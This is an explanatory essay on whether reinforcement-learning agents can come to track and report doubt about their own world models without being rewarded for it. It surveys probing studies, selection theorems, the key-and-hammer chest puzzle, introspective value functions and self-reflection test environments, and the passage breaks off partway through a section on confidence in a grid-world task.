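# Can an agent learn to report doubt about its own model when nothing rewards it for noticing?

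## What the question asks

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so as to collect more of it. Many such programs also have a model of their surroundings, and the model is sometimes wrong. A hiker whose map has failed a few times starts to distrust it and can tell a companion so. The question is whether a reinforcement-learning agent could similarly learn to doubt its model and report that doubt when nobody rewards it for spotting its own mistakes and nobody builds in a part for the purpose. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, but much of it, perhaps most, comes from people meaning different things by the same words.

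### An agent in a maze

Suppose a small program, the agent, has to get out of a maze of rooms connected by doors, which is its environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, here the view in front of it, and picks an action, such as turning, stepping forward or pushing a door. Its policy is the rule for choosing the next action based on what it has observed. In most current work the policy is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable weights. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for every other step. Most doors open when pushed, but a few sometimes stay shut.

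Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the sum of all rewards from the present step on, in which later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, Murphy (2024) works out a case with γ at 0.99, where a reward of 1 at the end is worth about 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and about 0.84 to an agent that needs 17. So if a stuck door adds two steps to the maze agent's route, it lowers the return by about 0.02. That difference is small, but repeated over many attempts it can be enough to shape a policy.

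A loss shapes the network differently from a reward. It is a formula that measures how far an output is from a target, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Designers usually turn the reward into a loss too and add the terms together, so one network can be trained for several goals at once. A designer who wants the network to assess itself can add a term that trains it to do so.

The maze agent also needs a memory, because doors look much alike and it cannot tell from its current view whether it has already tried this one. The common remedy is a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers, called its hidden state, from one step to the next and updates it with every observation so that it summarises the past. Murphy says that recurrent policies typically do not plan actions to gather information, because they have no explicit notion of uncertainty, but that such behaviour can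 arise through meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many related tasks and learns how to adapt to a new one. If so, we cannot tell what a trained network contains just from the lack of a dedicated part for uncertainty in its design.

A world model is the part of an agent that predicts what will happen next. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) gives the usual division: model-free agents learn by trial and error without an explicit representation of how the environment works, while model-based agents learn such a representation, and some use it to simulate possible futures before acting. A network with no separate predictor may still encode predictions in its hidden state, and "world model" here includes that implicit kind.

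The prediction error is the difference between what the model predicted and what the agent then observed. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, a study of simulated robots with failing sensors, uses the plain form

e = ‖ŝ − s‖²

where ŝ is the predicted next state and s the state that followed. Suppose the maze agent pushes a door and its model predicts the next room, but the same closed door is still there. The error jumps on that step and drops back on the next. Errors that occur on some steps and not on others, at a rate or in a pattern that the environment sets, are intermittent errors.

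An agent with a world model may not have access to its own prediction errors. The training procedure computes the error at every step to adjust the world model's weights, but the policy need not receive that number or any record of it. To distrust its model, the agent needs a self-assessment signal, which is an internal state or output that varies with how reliable the model's predictions are.

What such a signal should track depends on why the predictions fail. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of the agent's model, and more learning could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the world and remains however much the agent learns; *JUCAL* (2026) describes it as the uncertainty that a person who knew the true probabilities would still face. If a door sticks on a random tenth of pushes, even the best possible model can't predict which ones. If the door instead sticks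 whenever a lever two rooms back is down, an agent that hasn't found the rule may see much the same run of failures, but its prediction errors are due to its model.

The boundary between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on the model in use. A coin toss normally counts as aleatoric, as *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out, but someone who knew the full physical state of the coin could predict it better than chance. Whether more learning helps also depends on where the data comes from. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) proves that some uncertainty about the model survives any amount of data from the usual source but disappears with one observation from elsewhere. For example, an agent that trains only in the west wing of the maze may learn nothing about the doors in the east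 wing, however long it trains.

### Decodable, used, reported

Suppose someone trains the maze agent and says it "knows" when its model is unreliable. This might mean that an experimenter can read the information off the network, that the agent acts on it, or that the agent reports it. In practice, some of these can be true without the others.

To read information off a network, an experimenter trains a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from the network's internal activations. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of trained networks, explains that low accuracy shows either that the information is absent or that the probe is too weak to find it. The closest real case to the maze comes from *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*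 (2023), whose agents had to navigate without sight or a collision sensor. An agent that tries to step forward and finds that it has moved in an atypical way has probably hit something. Collisions and free movement were linearly separable in the agent's memory, and 10 of 3,072 neurons were enough to tell them apart with 96% accuracy, so the agents had in effect learned a collision sensor. But to distrust its model, an agent needs an estimate of how often its predictions fail, which is more than a record that a particular move failed.

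A probe alone cannot show whether the agent uses the information. The experimenter trains the probe after the network and separately from it, which *Probing Classifiers* (2021) treats as a main limitation of the method. Testing for use requires altering or deleting the information inside the network and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes such a test on image-processing networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the parts of the representation that covered the objects, but replacing those parts no longer affected the network's answer. In the middle layers, replacements changed the answer even though probes recovered little of the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that deleting features that both the probe and the model relied on changed the model's output far more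 than deleting the same number of features that only the probe relied on. A successful probe for unreliability in the maze agent would therefore not show whether the agent ever picks a different door because of that information.

A report is an output the agent produces that carries the self-assessment signal. For example, the maze agent could have a lamp that it can switch on. If the lamp tends to be lit when the agent's predictions are unreliable, the lamp is a report, and nobody needs a probe to see it. An agent can report doubt without acting on it. In a task from *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026), an agent lifts one cup at a time to find a hidden object, and should commit to an answer only when its stated belief picks one out. The agents often state that the answer is still open and then commit anyway. A maze agent might also act on its doubt without reporting it,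 by steering around bad doors for its whole life and never switching on the lamp.

### Where a signal can come from

There are four ways for an agent to end up with a self-assessment signal, and they differ in what, if anything, asked for it.

A designer can write the report of doubt by hand, without training the agent to produce it. Hong trained the policies first, fitted a separate world model to the data they collected, and then computed a "Doubt Index" from that model's errors. The index is a hand-written formula in the monitoring code. It compares a running average of the prediction error with a baseline from before the sensors began to drift, and raises a flag when the excess lasts for a set number of steps.

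The designer can also train the signal by giving it its own loss or reward. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), a second model learns to predict the errors of the agent's world model, as part of a scheme that rewards the agent for improving its predictions. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) applies the same idea to language models by adjusting the reward. Among answers that are already good, its method gives extra weight to those for which the model judged its own performance accurately.

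Adding a signal does not ensure that the agent uses it. Xie (2026), in *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration*, gave agents in a predator-and-prey world extra modules for confidence, surprise and self-prediction, with added losses for predicting the network's own future states. The confidence output became almost constant, with a standard deviation below 0.006, and when Xie raised or lowered the module outputs by hand, the agents' choice of actions barely changed. Handwritten signals and separately trained ones are both installed signals, meaning that the designer added something to produce them.

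A signal can also form because it helps with the task. Wu and Xiao (2026), in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, trained pairs of agents that could exchange only short coded messages. Each agent held a private fact that the other needed. The pair shared a reward for correct actions, and each message slightly reduced the sender's reward. Each agent also received an echo of its own last message, which the experimenters replaced with a random one a quarter of the time. The agents had no module for representing themselves and no training objective about their own states. They nonetheless learned to detect mismatches between the message they had meant to send and the echo, and to adjust what they sent next. Detection itself earned no reward, but a better-informed partner can earn both agents more. When a behaviour is rewarded only because it helps with the main task, the reward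 is called instrumental.

The last possibility is a by-product that helps with nothing. The maze agent's memory has to take in each new view, and the view after a failed push differs from the view after a successful one, so traces of past failures may remain in the hidden state whether or not any later computation uses them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* allows for "leftover" information of this sort. Wu and Xiao cite work by Immertreu and colleagues, who probed reinforcement-learning agents and found rudimentary world models and self-models as by-products of task training. They were by-products in the sense that no training objective targeted them, but they may still have helped the agents. Confirming that such a structure helps with nothing is hard, because an experimenter would have to remove it and find that the agent does as well as before.

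Emergent signals are those that form during training on another objective, with nothing added to produce them, whether or not they help with the task. For these signals, "without reward for noticing" can mean either that noticing isn't rewarded directly, though it may still lead to reward by helping with the task, or that it isn't rewarded directly or indirectly.

In one maze, two routes lead to the exit, and the doors on the shorter route have recently begun to stick. An agent that tracks how its predictions have been failing can switch routes and save steps. At Murphy's discount, saving two steps adds about 0.02 to the return on each attempt, so training reinforces whatever in the network does the noticing, even though the designer wrote no reward for it. In a second maze, a single corridor leads through a single door, and the best thing to do when the door sticks is to push again. An estimate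 of the model's reliability changes no action there, so it adds nothing to the return. If a probe finds such an estimate in that agent's memory, the estimate arose as a by-product.

The same distinction applies to the lamp. If a second agent watches the lamp and both agents share a reward, a lamp that accurately signals the first agent's doubts can increase that reward. If nobody watches the lamp and it affects nothing else, nothing in training favors linking it to the agent's doubts, and any link that appears needs another explanation. Two people can therefore agree on the facts about the agent in an experiment and still disagree about whether it reported doubt "without reward".

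### Three views

One view is that if an agent's prediction errors bear on its task, the environment will lead it to develop a self-assessment signal, and perhaps a report, without any part of its design being devoted to either. Wu and Xiao adopt a general hypothesis of this kind under the heading "environment shapes behavior".

Others argue that a designer who wants an agent to report doubt about its model must build in or train self-assessment, because task reward alone will tend to leave any signal of doubt weak, unused or unreported.

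The remaining view is that a useful signal may emerge but would not amount to introspection, which is roughly knowledge of one's own states from the inside. On this view, the agent is responding to evidence about its results, as an outside observer with the same evidence could.

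## The case that the environment is enough

In the maze with two routes, the task itself gave the agent a reason to keep track of its failed predictions. The environmental view is that whenever errors bear on what to do next, an agent must keep track of them to act well, so training for the task alone will teach it to do so.

This argument claims that good behaviour requires keeping track of errors, and that training will produce good behaviour. The first claim has fairly strong mathematical support. The second holds in some experiments and fails in others.

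### A key that may no longer work

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) introduces a text puzzle in which one can calculate exactly how much a player should doubt what it has learned. A locked chest blocks the way out of a room, and a key and a hammer lie beside it. In the normal world, the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer never does. In the changed world, only the hammer works. A failed attempt produces the message "nothing" in both worlds, so a player whose key has just failed may have been unlucky or may be using the wrong tool.

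Let v be the probability, before any attempt, that the world has changed. After k failures of the key, Bayes' rule raises that probability to

π(k) = v / (v + (1 − v) · 0.2ᵏ)

The key fails with probability 0.2 in the normal world and always fails in the changed world. Each failure therefore multiplies the likelihood of the normal world by 0.2 and leaves that of the changed world the same. With an assumed v of 0.1, the probability that the world has changed is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 0.36, after one failure. After two failures, it is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.04), or about 0.74.

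If only one attempt remains, the key will work with probability 0.8 × (1 − π) and the hammer with probability π. These are equal when π is 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44, and above that the hammer is more likely to work. After one failure, the player should try the key again, because it works with probability 0.51 and the hammer with probability 0.36. After two failures, the player should use the hammer, which works with probability 0.74, compared with 0.21 for the key. A player that can't tell one failure from two will make the wrong choice in one of these situations.

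The number π has the makings of a self-assessment signal. The player has learned that the key opens the chest, and π rises as that prediction becomes less reliable. (One can dispute whether it concerns the player's own model or only the lock.)

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained small language models from scratch on 9 million of these games, all played by a scripted player that switched to the hammer with probability π(k) after k failures. For a rule that changed in 5% of games, the trained models gave the hammer a probability of 22% after one failure and 56% after two, where Bayes' rule gives 21% and 57%. For a rule that changed in 30% of games, they gave it 67% after a single failure. The models had learned to account for both how often the key had failed and how reliable each rule was.

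This training included no loss or output head for self-assessment, but the result supports the environmental view less than it seems to. The models learned by predicting the text of games in which the player already hedged correctly, so they could copy the right amount of doubt. Their input also included the game so far, which let them look back at the failures without having to store a count of them.

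The experimenters then trained the same models further by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for leaving the room in time and 0 otherwise. This moved the models toward the better choice in each situation, rather than strengthening their habit of using the key, which wins most games. For the more reliable rule, the hammer's share of choices after one failure fell from 22% to 10%, and its share after two failures rose from 56% to 77%. For the less reliable rule, its share after one failure rose from 67% to 84%. On new problems, reinforcement learning closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original models and the best possible policy.

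The models chose better, but their choices reflected less accurately how much doubt the evidence justified. Reward in this game depends on which tool the player picks, so a player that is 57% sure of the change should pick the same tool as one that is 99% sure. The network may still contain a graded estimate of that probability, but Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did not look inside their models.

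### Which errors are worth remembering

How much an agent gains from tracking its errors depends on the pattern in which they come. Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain an event is. If an error occurs on each step with a known probability p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An agent learns something from seeing whether its latest prediction failed only if errors are intermittent. When errors never occur or always occur, H is 0. At an error rate of 25%, each step carries 0.81 bits, not far below the maximum of 1 bit at a rate of 50%.

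But entropy measures how much the agent learns when it sees the next error, and old errors may not help predict that error. Suppose the agent knows that the door sticks at random on 25% of pushes. The chance that it will stick on the next push is 25% whether the last ten pushes all failed or all succeeded. Training can store that rate in the network's weights, so the agent has no reason to remember any particular failure.

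Now suppose the errors cluster. After an error, the next prediction fails with probability 0.7, and after a correct prediction it fails with probability 0.1. The long-run error rate is still 25%. Knowing whether the last prediction failed reduces the uncertainty about the next one from 0.81 bits to 0.57, so remembering one step provides about 0.24 bits.

Memory also helps when errors are independent but the agent does not know their rate. In the puzzle, for example, the key fails independently on 20% of attempts in the normal world and on every attempt in the changed one, so the number of failures is evidence about which rate applies.

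But predicting the next error helps the agent only if the prediction can change what it does. Suppose a side door always opens with probability 0.6, while the main door fails in the clustered pattern just described, and the agent can see on every step whether the main door would have opened. An agent that ignores the past should always choose the main door, which opens 75% of the time. An agent that takes the side door whenever the main door has just failed gets through about 83% of the time. If the side door opened with probability 0.2, the main door would be the better choice even after a failure, so the agent would gain nothing by predicting the errors, even though they would be just as predictable.

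A single random error can matter too if it calls for a response. Suppose a door sticks at random and only a lever three rooms away will free it. The failure doesn't help the agent predict whether other doors will stick, but the agent has to remember it until it reaches the lever. The blind navigation agents had a similar reason to register collisions, since a blocked step leaves an agent somewhere other than where it was heading. But an agent can remember one failure without estimating how far it can trust its predictions. The environment gives it a reason to make that estimate when the error rate is unknown or changing and the best action depends on that rate.

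If the rate changes, the agent also has to discount old errors at the right speed. A simple running estimate moves a fraction α of the way toward each new outcome:

r ← r + α(e − r)

where e is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. With α at 0.1, the estimate takes about seven steps to cover half the distance to a new rate, and with α at 0.5 it takes one. The faster estimate is also much noisier. At a steady rate of 25%, it typically strays from the truth by 0.25, compared with 0.10 for the slower one. A high α therefore suits a volatile world, in which the rate changes often, and a low α suits a stable one.

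Recurrent networks can learn from reward to adjust how fast they learn. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, trained a recurrent network on choice tasks in which the odds of reward were stable in some stretches and switched often in others. After training, with its weights frozen, the network still learned faster from each outcome in the volatile stretches, through changes in its hidden state. This is close to what the environmental view predicts. However, the network was tracking the odds of reward, and it received the reward as an input at every step. An agent whose prediction errors only occasionally affect its reward has much less to learn from.

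### What good performance forces an agent to represent

Selection theorems generalize the argument beyond the single cases of the chest and the doors. They show what an agent must contain, given how well it performs on a family of tasks, regardless of its design or training.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem of this kind about agents that can pursue many goals. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the probabilities of moving between them never change, and that the agent always sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent must choose its actions deterministically, and its probability of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

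The proof extracts the agent's knowledge by offering it either-or goals. Take a lock that opens with a fixed probability P. The agent has to try it 100 times, and its first action commits it to one of two outcomes: the lock opens at most k times, or it opens more than k times. If P is 0.8, a competent agent will commit to "more than k" when k is 50 and to "at most k" when k is 90. By raising k step by step and watching where the choice flips, an outsider can estimate P without looking inside the agent. The error of the estimate P̂ obeys

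|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For a lock with P = 0.8 and an agent with δ = 0.1, the bound is about 0.19 when n = 11 and about 0.06 when n = 101. So the longer the sequences of sub-goals an agent can handle, the more accurately its policy must encode how the world behaves. Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

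An agent that knows the lock opens 80% of the time also knows how often the prediction "it will open" fails, so the theorem does imply some knowledge of reliability. But the rate is fixed, and the agent can store it in its weights without tracking errors as they occur. The theorem does not cover the chest puzzle, because the player cannot see whether the world has changed. Richens and colleagues also caution that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it for planning or anything else.

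*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose at random and do not see the full state, provided that δ is below 1/2. Cifuentes points out the odd consequence that even if every state looked the same to the agent, success on the goals would still imply that its policy encodes the hidden probabilities. This is because the goals are about the hidden states. The agent only has to pick the more likely of two outcomes with its first action. It can then move at random, and it may achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals are about observations instead, an agent that sees every state as the same can be optimal without knowing anything about the hidden states.

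Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, gets closer to the question of tracking by asking what an agent must distinguish in memory. Each task specifies a series of actions and a possible result, and the agent bets on whether the result will follow. Regret is the fraction of the best achievable success rate that the agent gives up. Nayebi bounds only the average regret over many bets, so the agent can fail badly at some of them. The agent can also choose at random.

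Consider two histories that end in the same observation, and a bet that should go opposite ways after them. The result has a probability of at least ½ + γ after one history and at most ½ − γ after the other. If the agent's memory is in the same state after both, the agent has to bet the same way after both, and it loses on at least one. Nayebi shows that its average regret is then at least

q · 2γ / (1 + 2γ)

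where q is the share of cases in which the memory merges two histories and the bet separates them.

In the chest puzzle, one failure and two failures both end in the message "nothing". Suppose the bet is that the hammer will open the chest. With the assumed v of 0.1, the probability that it will is 0.36 after one failure and 0.74 after two, so γ is about 0.14. If every case is like this one, an agent whose memory merges the two counts loses at least 22% of its achievable success, averaged over the two histories. The minimum loss falls to about 2% if one case in ten is like this, and to zero if none is, because the theorem requires an agent to remember only what its tasks test.

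It also doesn't force the agent to estimate its doubt exactly. After three failures, the probability that the hammer will work is 0.93, and the right bet is the same as after two. For this bet, remembering whether there have been at least two failures is as good as keeping a full count. Nayebi proves that, in general, even perfect yes-or-no betting does not reveal the probabilities behind the bets. This fits the chest puzzle results, in which reinforcement learning made the models more decisive and less calibrated.

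Other tasks require a graded estimate. Nayebi has the agent choose between a bet on the result and each of K lotteries with different known chances of winning. The agent should take a lottery only when it is more likely to win than the bet, so the point at which it switches shows how likely it thinks the result is. If the average regret is δ, the mean squared error of an estimate read off these choices is at most 2δ + 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and an average regret of 1%, the typical error is at most 0.15. In a maze, fallback routes of different known reliability could serve as the lotteries. An agent that meets many of them needs to know how reliable its model is, not only whether the model has become less reliable than a single fallback.

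Nayebi applies the same reasoning to hidden regimes, such as periods when the doors work and periods when they stick. If two regimes can produce the same last observation but call for opposite confident bets, an agent with low enough regret must have a memory that distinguishes them. Nayebi compares such memory variables to emotions and, more cautiously, relates the results to theories of consciousness, but the proof requires only that the memory differ between regimes.

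These theorems guarantee the least about rare errors. If a door sticks once in 1,000 pushes, the bound from Richens and colleagues, with n at 101 and δ at 0.1, allows an error of about 0.005 in the agent's estimate, nearly five times the true rate. The agent could treat the door as perfectly reliable and still satisfy the bound. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing about the transition probabilities can be recovered from the policy of an agent whose goals concern only the next step, even if the agent is optimal. Nayebi has to assume that the bets are not all near coin flips and that the right answer is sometimes yes and sometimes no. Otherwise an agent that always bets yes could do well without remembering anything.

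In Nayebi's setting, the agent places each bet through a "report bit", an output that has no effect on the environment, much like the lamp in the maze. But the task scores the bit, so the agent has a direct reason to set it correctly. The agents that learned to detect their own corrupted messages also had a reason to communicate well, since they shared a reward with the partner who read them. An environment can reward reports of doubt, and the argument for tracking errors then extends to reporting them. But the theorems give no reason to expect a report that affects neither the world nor the score.

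### Whether training gets there

A selection theorem applies to agents that already perform well and doesn't guarantee that training will produce one. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019), in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, offer some of the more direct evidence that reward for a task can produce a predictive model. In their method, observational dropout, the agent receives a real observation at each step with probability p. Otherwise it receives one that an internal network generates from the previous observation and action. Each real observation replaces the generated one, and the network continues from there. The experimenters trained the policy and the internal network together to collect reward. No loss compared generated observations with real ones, so the network could generate anything that led to good actions.

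One task was to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it. Agents still solved it when only 10% of their observations were real, and at 5% they solved it about half the time. To find out whether the internal network had learned to predict the world, Freeman and colleagues trained new policies entirely on its generated observations and then moved them to the real task. Some of these policies could swing the pole up and balance it for a while. This worked more often with networks from agents that had received few real observations. When real observations were plentiful, the agent could solve the task without a predictive model, and none formed.

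The models were accurate mainly where the task required it. In a grid world where agents collected apples and avoided fires, a typical internal network predicted how the view would change when the agent moved down or right, but not in other directions. In a racing game, agents could still drive with 70% of the frames missing, though the model tended to leave out the car's forward motion unless a turn was in view. The selection theorems give reason to expect such gaps.

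This is good evidence that prediction can form without a prediction loss, although the designers supplied the internal network as a separate part. It is not evidence of a self-assessment signal. The model's errors build up, so an agent here has reason to trust its observations less the longer it has gone without a real one. But the policy is not told which observations are real, and it never receives a real observation together with the generated one it replaced. Freeman and colleagues tested how well the models predicted and how useful they were, but not whether the agents kept track of when to rely on them.

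The chest puzzle shows how training can miss a behaviour that would earn reward. Reinforcement learning can strengthen an action only if the agent sometimes tries it and succeeds. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues made the timely switch to the hammer rarer in the games the models first imitated, then trained them on the same reward as before. The algorithm compares groups of attempts at the same problem. When the imitated games contained the switch in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned it. When they contained it in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs did. Training cut the models' already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key usually worked and reward kept strengthening its use.

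The puzzle was the same in all these runs, and switching after two failures would have earned the same reward in each. So whether the environment is enough depends partly on what the agent already does when training starts and how long training lasts. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict success from the number of groups expected to contain at least one win with the hammer. A run with about 35 such groups had even odds of learning the switch. At the 1-in-232 level, where no run had learned the switch before, 15 of 20 learned it with four to eight times as much training.

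In most runs, the agent learned to switch tools on all nine tested rules or on none. In one run, the probability of switching on one rule rose by 93 percentage points, although the agent had never tried the alternative tool on that rule during reinforcement learning and so had never been rewarded for it. It had learned a general habit of trying the other tool after the usual one failed.

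## The case that self-assessment has to be built in or trained

Reinforcement learning made the chest-puzzle players more successful but less well calibrated. This is expected if self-assessment has to be built in or trained. Doing a task well and knowing how well one does it are different abilities, and reward for the task trains only the first. To estimate its own reliability well, an agent therefore needs a component that computes the estimate or an objective that rewards its accuracy. An estimate produced in either way can be as accurate and useful as one that formed by itself.

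Psychologists distinguish type-1 performance, which is how often someone's decisions are right, from type-2 performance, which is how well their confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, points to blindsight, in which patients can tell visual stimuli apart at better than chance without being aware of seeing them, and so have no basis for judging when they are right. Language models may show a milder version of this gap. According to *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026), their confidence depends largely on how hard a question is for such models in general, rather than on what the individual model knows.

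The argument also has a mechanical side. Suppose the maze agent has an output c between 0 and 1 for its confidence that its next prediction will be right, and the prediction is in fact right with probability p. A designer can train c with a cross-entropy loss, which is −ln c when the prediction is right and −ln(1 − c) when it is wrong. The average loss is

−p ln c − (1 − p) ln(1 − c)

and it is smallest when c equals p. If p is 0.8, a confidence of 0.8 costs 0.50 on average and a confidence of 0.99 costs 0.93, so training pushes the output toward the true rate. It can do so on every step, because the next observation shows whether the prediction was right and nobody has to supply the answer. To earn task reward, c usually needs only to fall on the correct side of a switching point, as in the chest puzzle, since few tasks offer as many fallbacks of known reliability as Nayebi's lotteries.

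### Learning to predict one's own errors

One way to build the signal is to treat the agent's errors as one more thing to predict. Reinforcement learning already has a tool for this, the general value function, which predicts the discounted sum of any signal x the agent receives and not only of reward. After each step from state s to state s′, the agent computes a temporal-difference error and corrects its prediction v:

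δ = x + γv(s′) − v(s)

v(s) ← v(s) + αδ

*Introspective Agents* (Sherstan, White and colleagues, 2016) proposes feeding signals from an agent's learning back into its learning system. If a second general value function takes the first one's squared error, δ², as its signal, it learns how large an error to expect from the first in each state.

With γ set to 0, the maze agent's v predicts only whether the next push will open the door (1) or not (0). For a door that opens on 75% of pushes, v settles near 0.75. The squared error is then about 0.06 when the door opens and 0.56 when it sticks, so the second prediction settles near 0.19. If the door always opens, the second prediction goes to 0.

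A low expected error means little if the agent has hardly any experience of the door. Sherstan and colleagues therefore add a measure of variance and a measure of how often the agent has visited a state, which it can learn by predicting a constant signal. They illustrate this with a robot in a grid of nine cells that predicts the colour of the walls but sees a wall's colour only by moving into it. The robot prefers to move up and left, and the colour of the upper wall keeps changing. In the upper left corner, it has plenty of experience in both directions, but it can trust only its prediction for the left wall, because errors for the upper wall remain high. In the lower right, it has too little experience to trust any prediction. The illustration in this position paper shows that an agent can learn such estimates, but it does not test whether they help the agent earn more reward.

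*Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) connected an estimate of this kind to an agent's choices in simulated play. The agent had a camera, shared a room with one or two objects, and received no external reward. In the main version, its world model predicted an action from images taken before and after it. A second network, the self-model, used the last two images and a possible next action to predict the world model's loss at each of the next T steps. It assigned probabilities to ranges of loss and was trained with a cross-entropy loss against the losses that followed.

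The policy was a fixed formula that added up the expected losses over the T steps and chose actions with higher totals more often, so the agent sought out whatever it expected its world model to get wrong. At first the agents mostly moved themselves around, and the world model's loss fell as it learned the effects of those movements. The loss then rose as the agents turned to the objects, whose behaviour was harder to predict. Interactions with objects grew to about 60% of all frames in the main version, far more than in agents that acted at random. With two objects in the room and T at 40, agents later brought the objects together and played with both, which they did not do with T at 5.

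The self-model clearly guided behaviour here, but through a formula the designers had supplied. Even an accurate forecast of error can be a poor guide to what is worth learning. Haber and colleagues describe an agent pressing an object into the floor. The object stays still however hard the agent presses, so no model could infer the force from the images, and an agent that seeks high loss may keep pressing.

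### Inferring a hidden state of one's own

A designer can also write down in advance how the agent should interpret its own results. Petrowski and Gašić (2026), in *Exploration Through Introspection*, did this with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that an unseen state changes from step to step and produces visible signs, both with known probabilities. The unseen state was "pain" or "no pain", and the signs came from the agent's "happiness", a weighted sum of up to three components: the reward, the reward compared with what the agent expected, and the reward compared with a fixed aspiration level. Negative happiness counted as a noxious sign and anything else as a harmless one.

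Let b be the agent's current belief that it is in pain. In the "normal" model, pain persists with probability 0.3 and begins with probability 0.2, so before the next sign the belief becomes

m = 0.3b + 0.2(1 − b)

A noxious sign has probability 0.8 in pain and 0.1 otherwise, and Bayes' rule then gives

b′ = 0.8m / (0.8m + 0.1(1 − m))

The belief starts at 0.22 and rises to about 0.70 after one noxious sign and 0.75 after two. A harmless sign at the start lowers it to about 0.06. The agent subtracts a multiple of this belief from its happiness and learns from the result. When happiness depends on expectations, the belief roughly tracks disappointment over time, which is related to prediction error but gives no specific information about a world model.

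The agents looked for food in a small grid, and in one version the food moved to another corner after every 1,250 steps. When happiness was based on reward and expectation, the best agents without the pain signal spent an average of 2,371 of their 5,000 steps at the food, and the best agents with it spent 3,814. The "chronic" version of the model did better still, at 4,215, which weakens the result as evidence for built-in self-assessment.

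In the chronic version, a noxious sign has probability 0.6 in both states. The signs therefore carry no information, and the belief settles at 0.78 whatever happens to the agent. Its reward falls by nearly the same amount on every step, as Petrowski and Gašić note. For some agents, happiness consisted only of the comparison with a fixed aspiration level, which already works like a constant penalty. These agents gained next to nothing from either version, spending 4,171 steps at the food without pain, 4,173 with the normal version and 4,178 with the chronic one. Most of the benefit probably came from a penalty that made familiar options less attractive and so encouraged exploration, which did not require the agents to have any information about their own state.

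### Making reward depend on self-knowledge

The designer may instead leave the agent unchanged and change what earns reward. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) describes environments that run a copy of the agent to find out what the agent would do in some other situation. Reward can then depend on what the copy does.

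In the Tempting Button environment, a quarter of the rooms contain a button. The agent gains 1 if it pushes the button and loses 1 if it doesn't. In the other rooms, the agent's action has no effect. Instead, the environment runs a copy of the agent on the same history with a button added, and the agent loses 1 if the copy pushes the button and gains 1 if it doesn't. An agent that always pushes the button averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per turn, and an agent that never pushes it averages +0.5. After 100,000 steps, four standard learning algorithms had averages between −0.24 and −0.50.

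Other environments in the collection reward self-knowledge more directly. One rewards the agent for correctly judging whether statements about which action it would take after a given observation are true or false. Another rewards it for acting as it would if its learning rate were halved.

Alexander and colleagues argue that an agent must consider its own hypothetical behaviour to do well across many such environments. The button results are at least one example of reward that depends on self-knowledge but does not produce it. But the best policy in that case is never to push the button, and a method that compared whole policies by their total reward could find it without self-reflection. The four algorithms may have failed because they credited each reward to the action taken in that room, when the reward depended on what the agent would have done in a different room.

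The experimenters also hand-coded a form of self-examination they call a reality check. The modified agent checks whether it would have taken the past actions in its history. If not, it repeats its first action from then on. A real history always passes, so the agent behaves as before in an ordinary environment, and the check affects only copies that an environment runs through invented histories. The check raised the scores of two standard algorithms on two tasks that combined pole balancing with rewards for hypothetical behaviour. Alexander and colleagues explain that a copy stuck on one action makes the rewards easier to predict, so the agent improved because it became simpler to simulate, not because it learned more about itself.

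### Removing the part that carries confidence

If reliable confidence needs its own part, removing that part should make confidence unreliable but leave task performance intact. Phua tested this in a small grid world. The agent sees one of two cues through noise and moves to one of two zones to indicate which it was. On half the trials, it also outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. A confidence above 0.5 counts as a bet, which wins 1 if the agent's answer is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. A lower confidence counts as declining to bet and earns 0.

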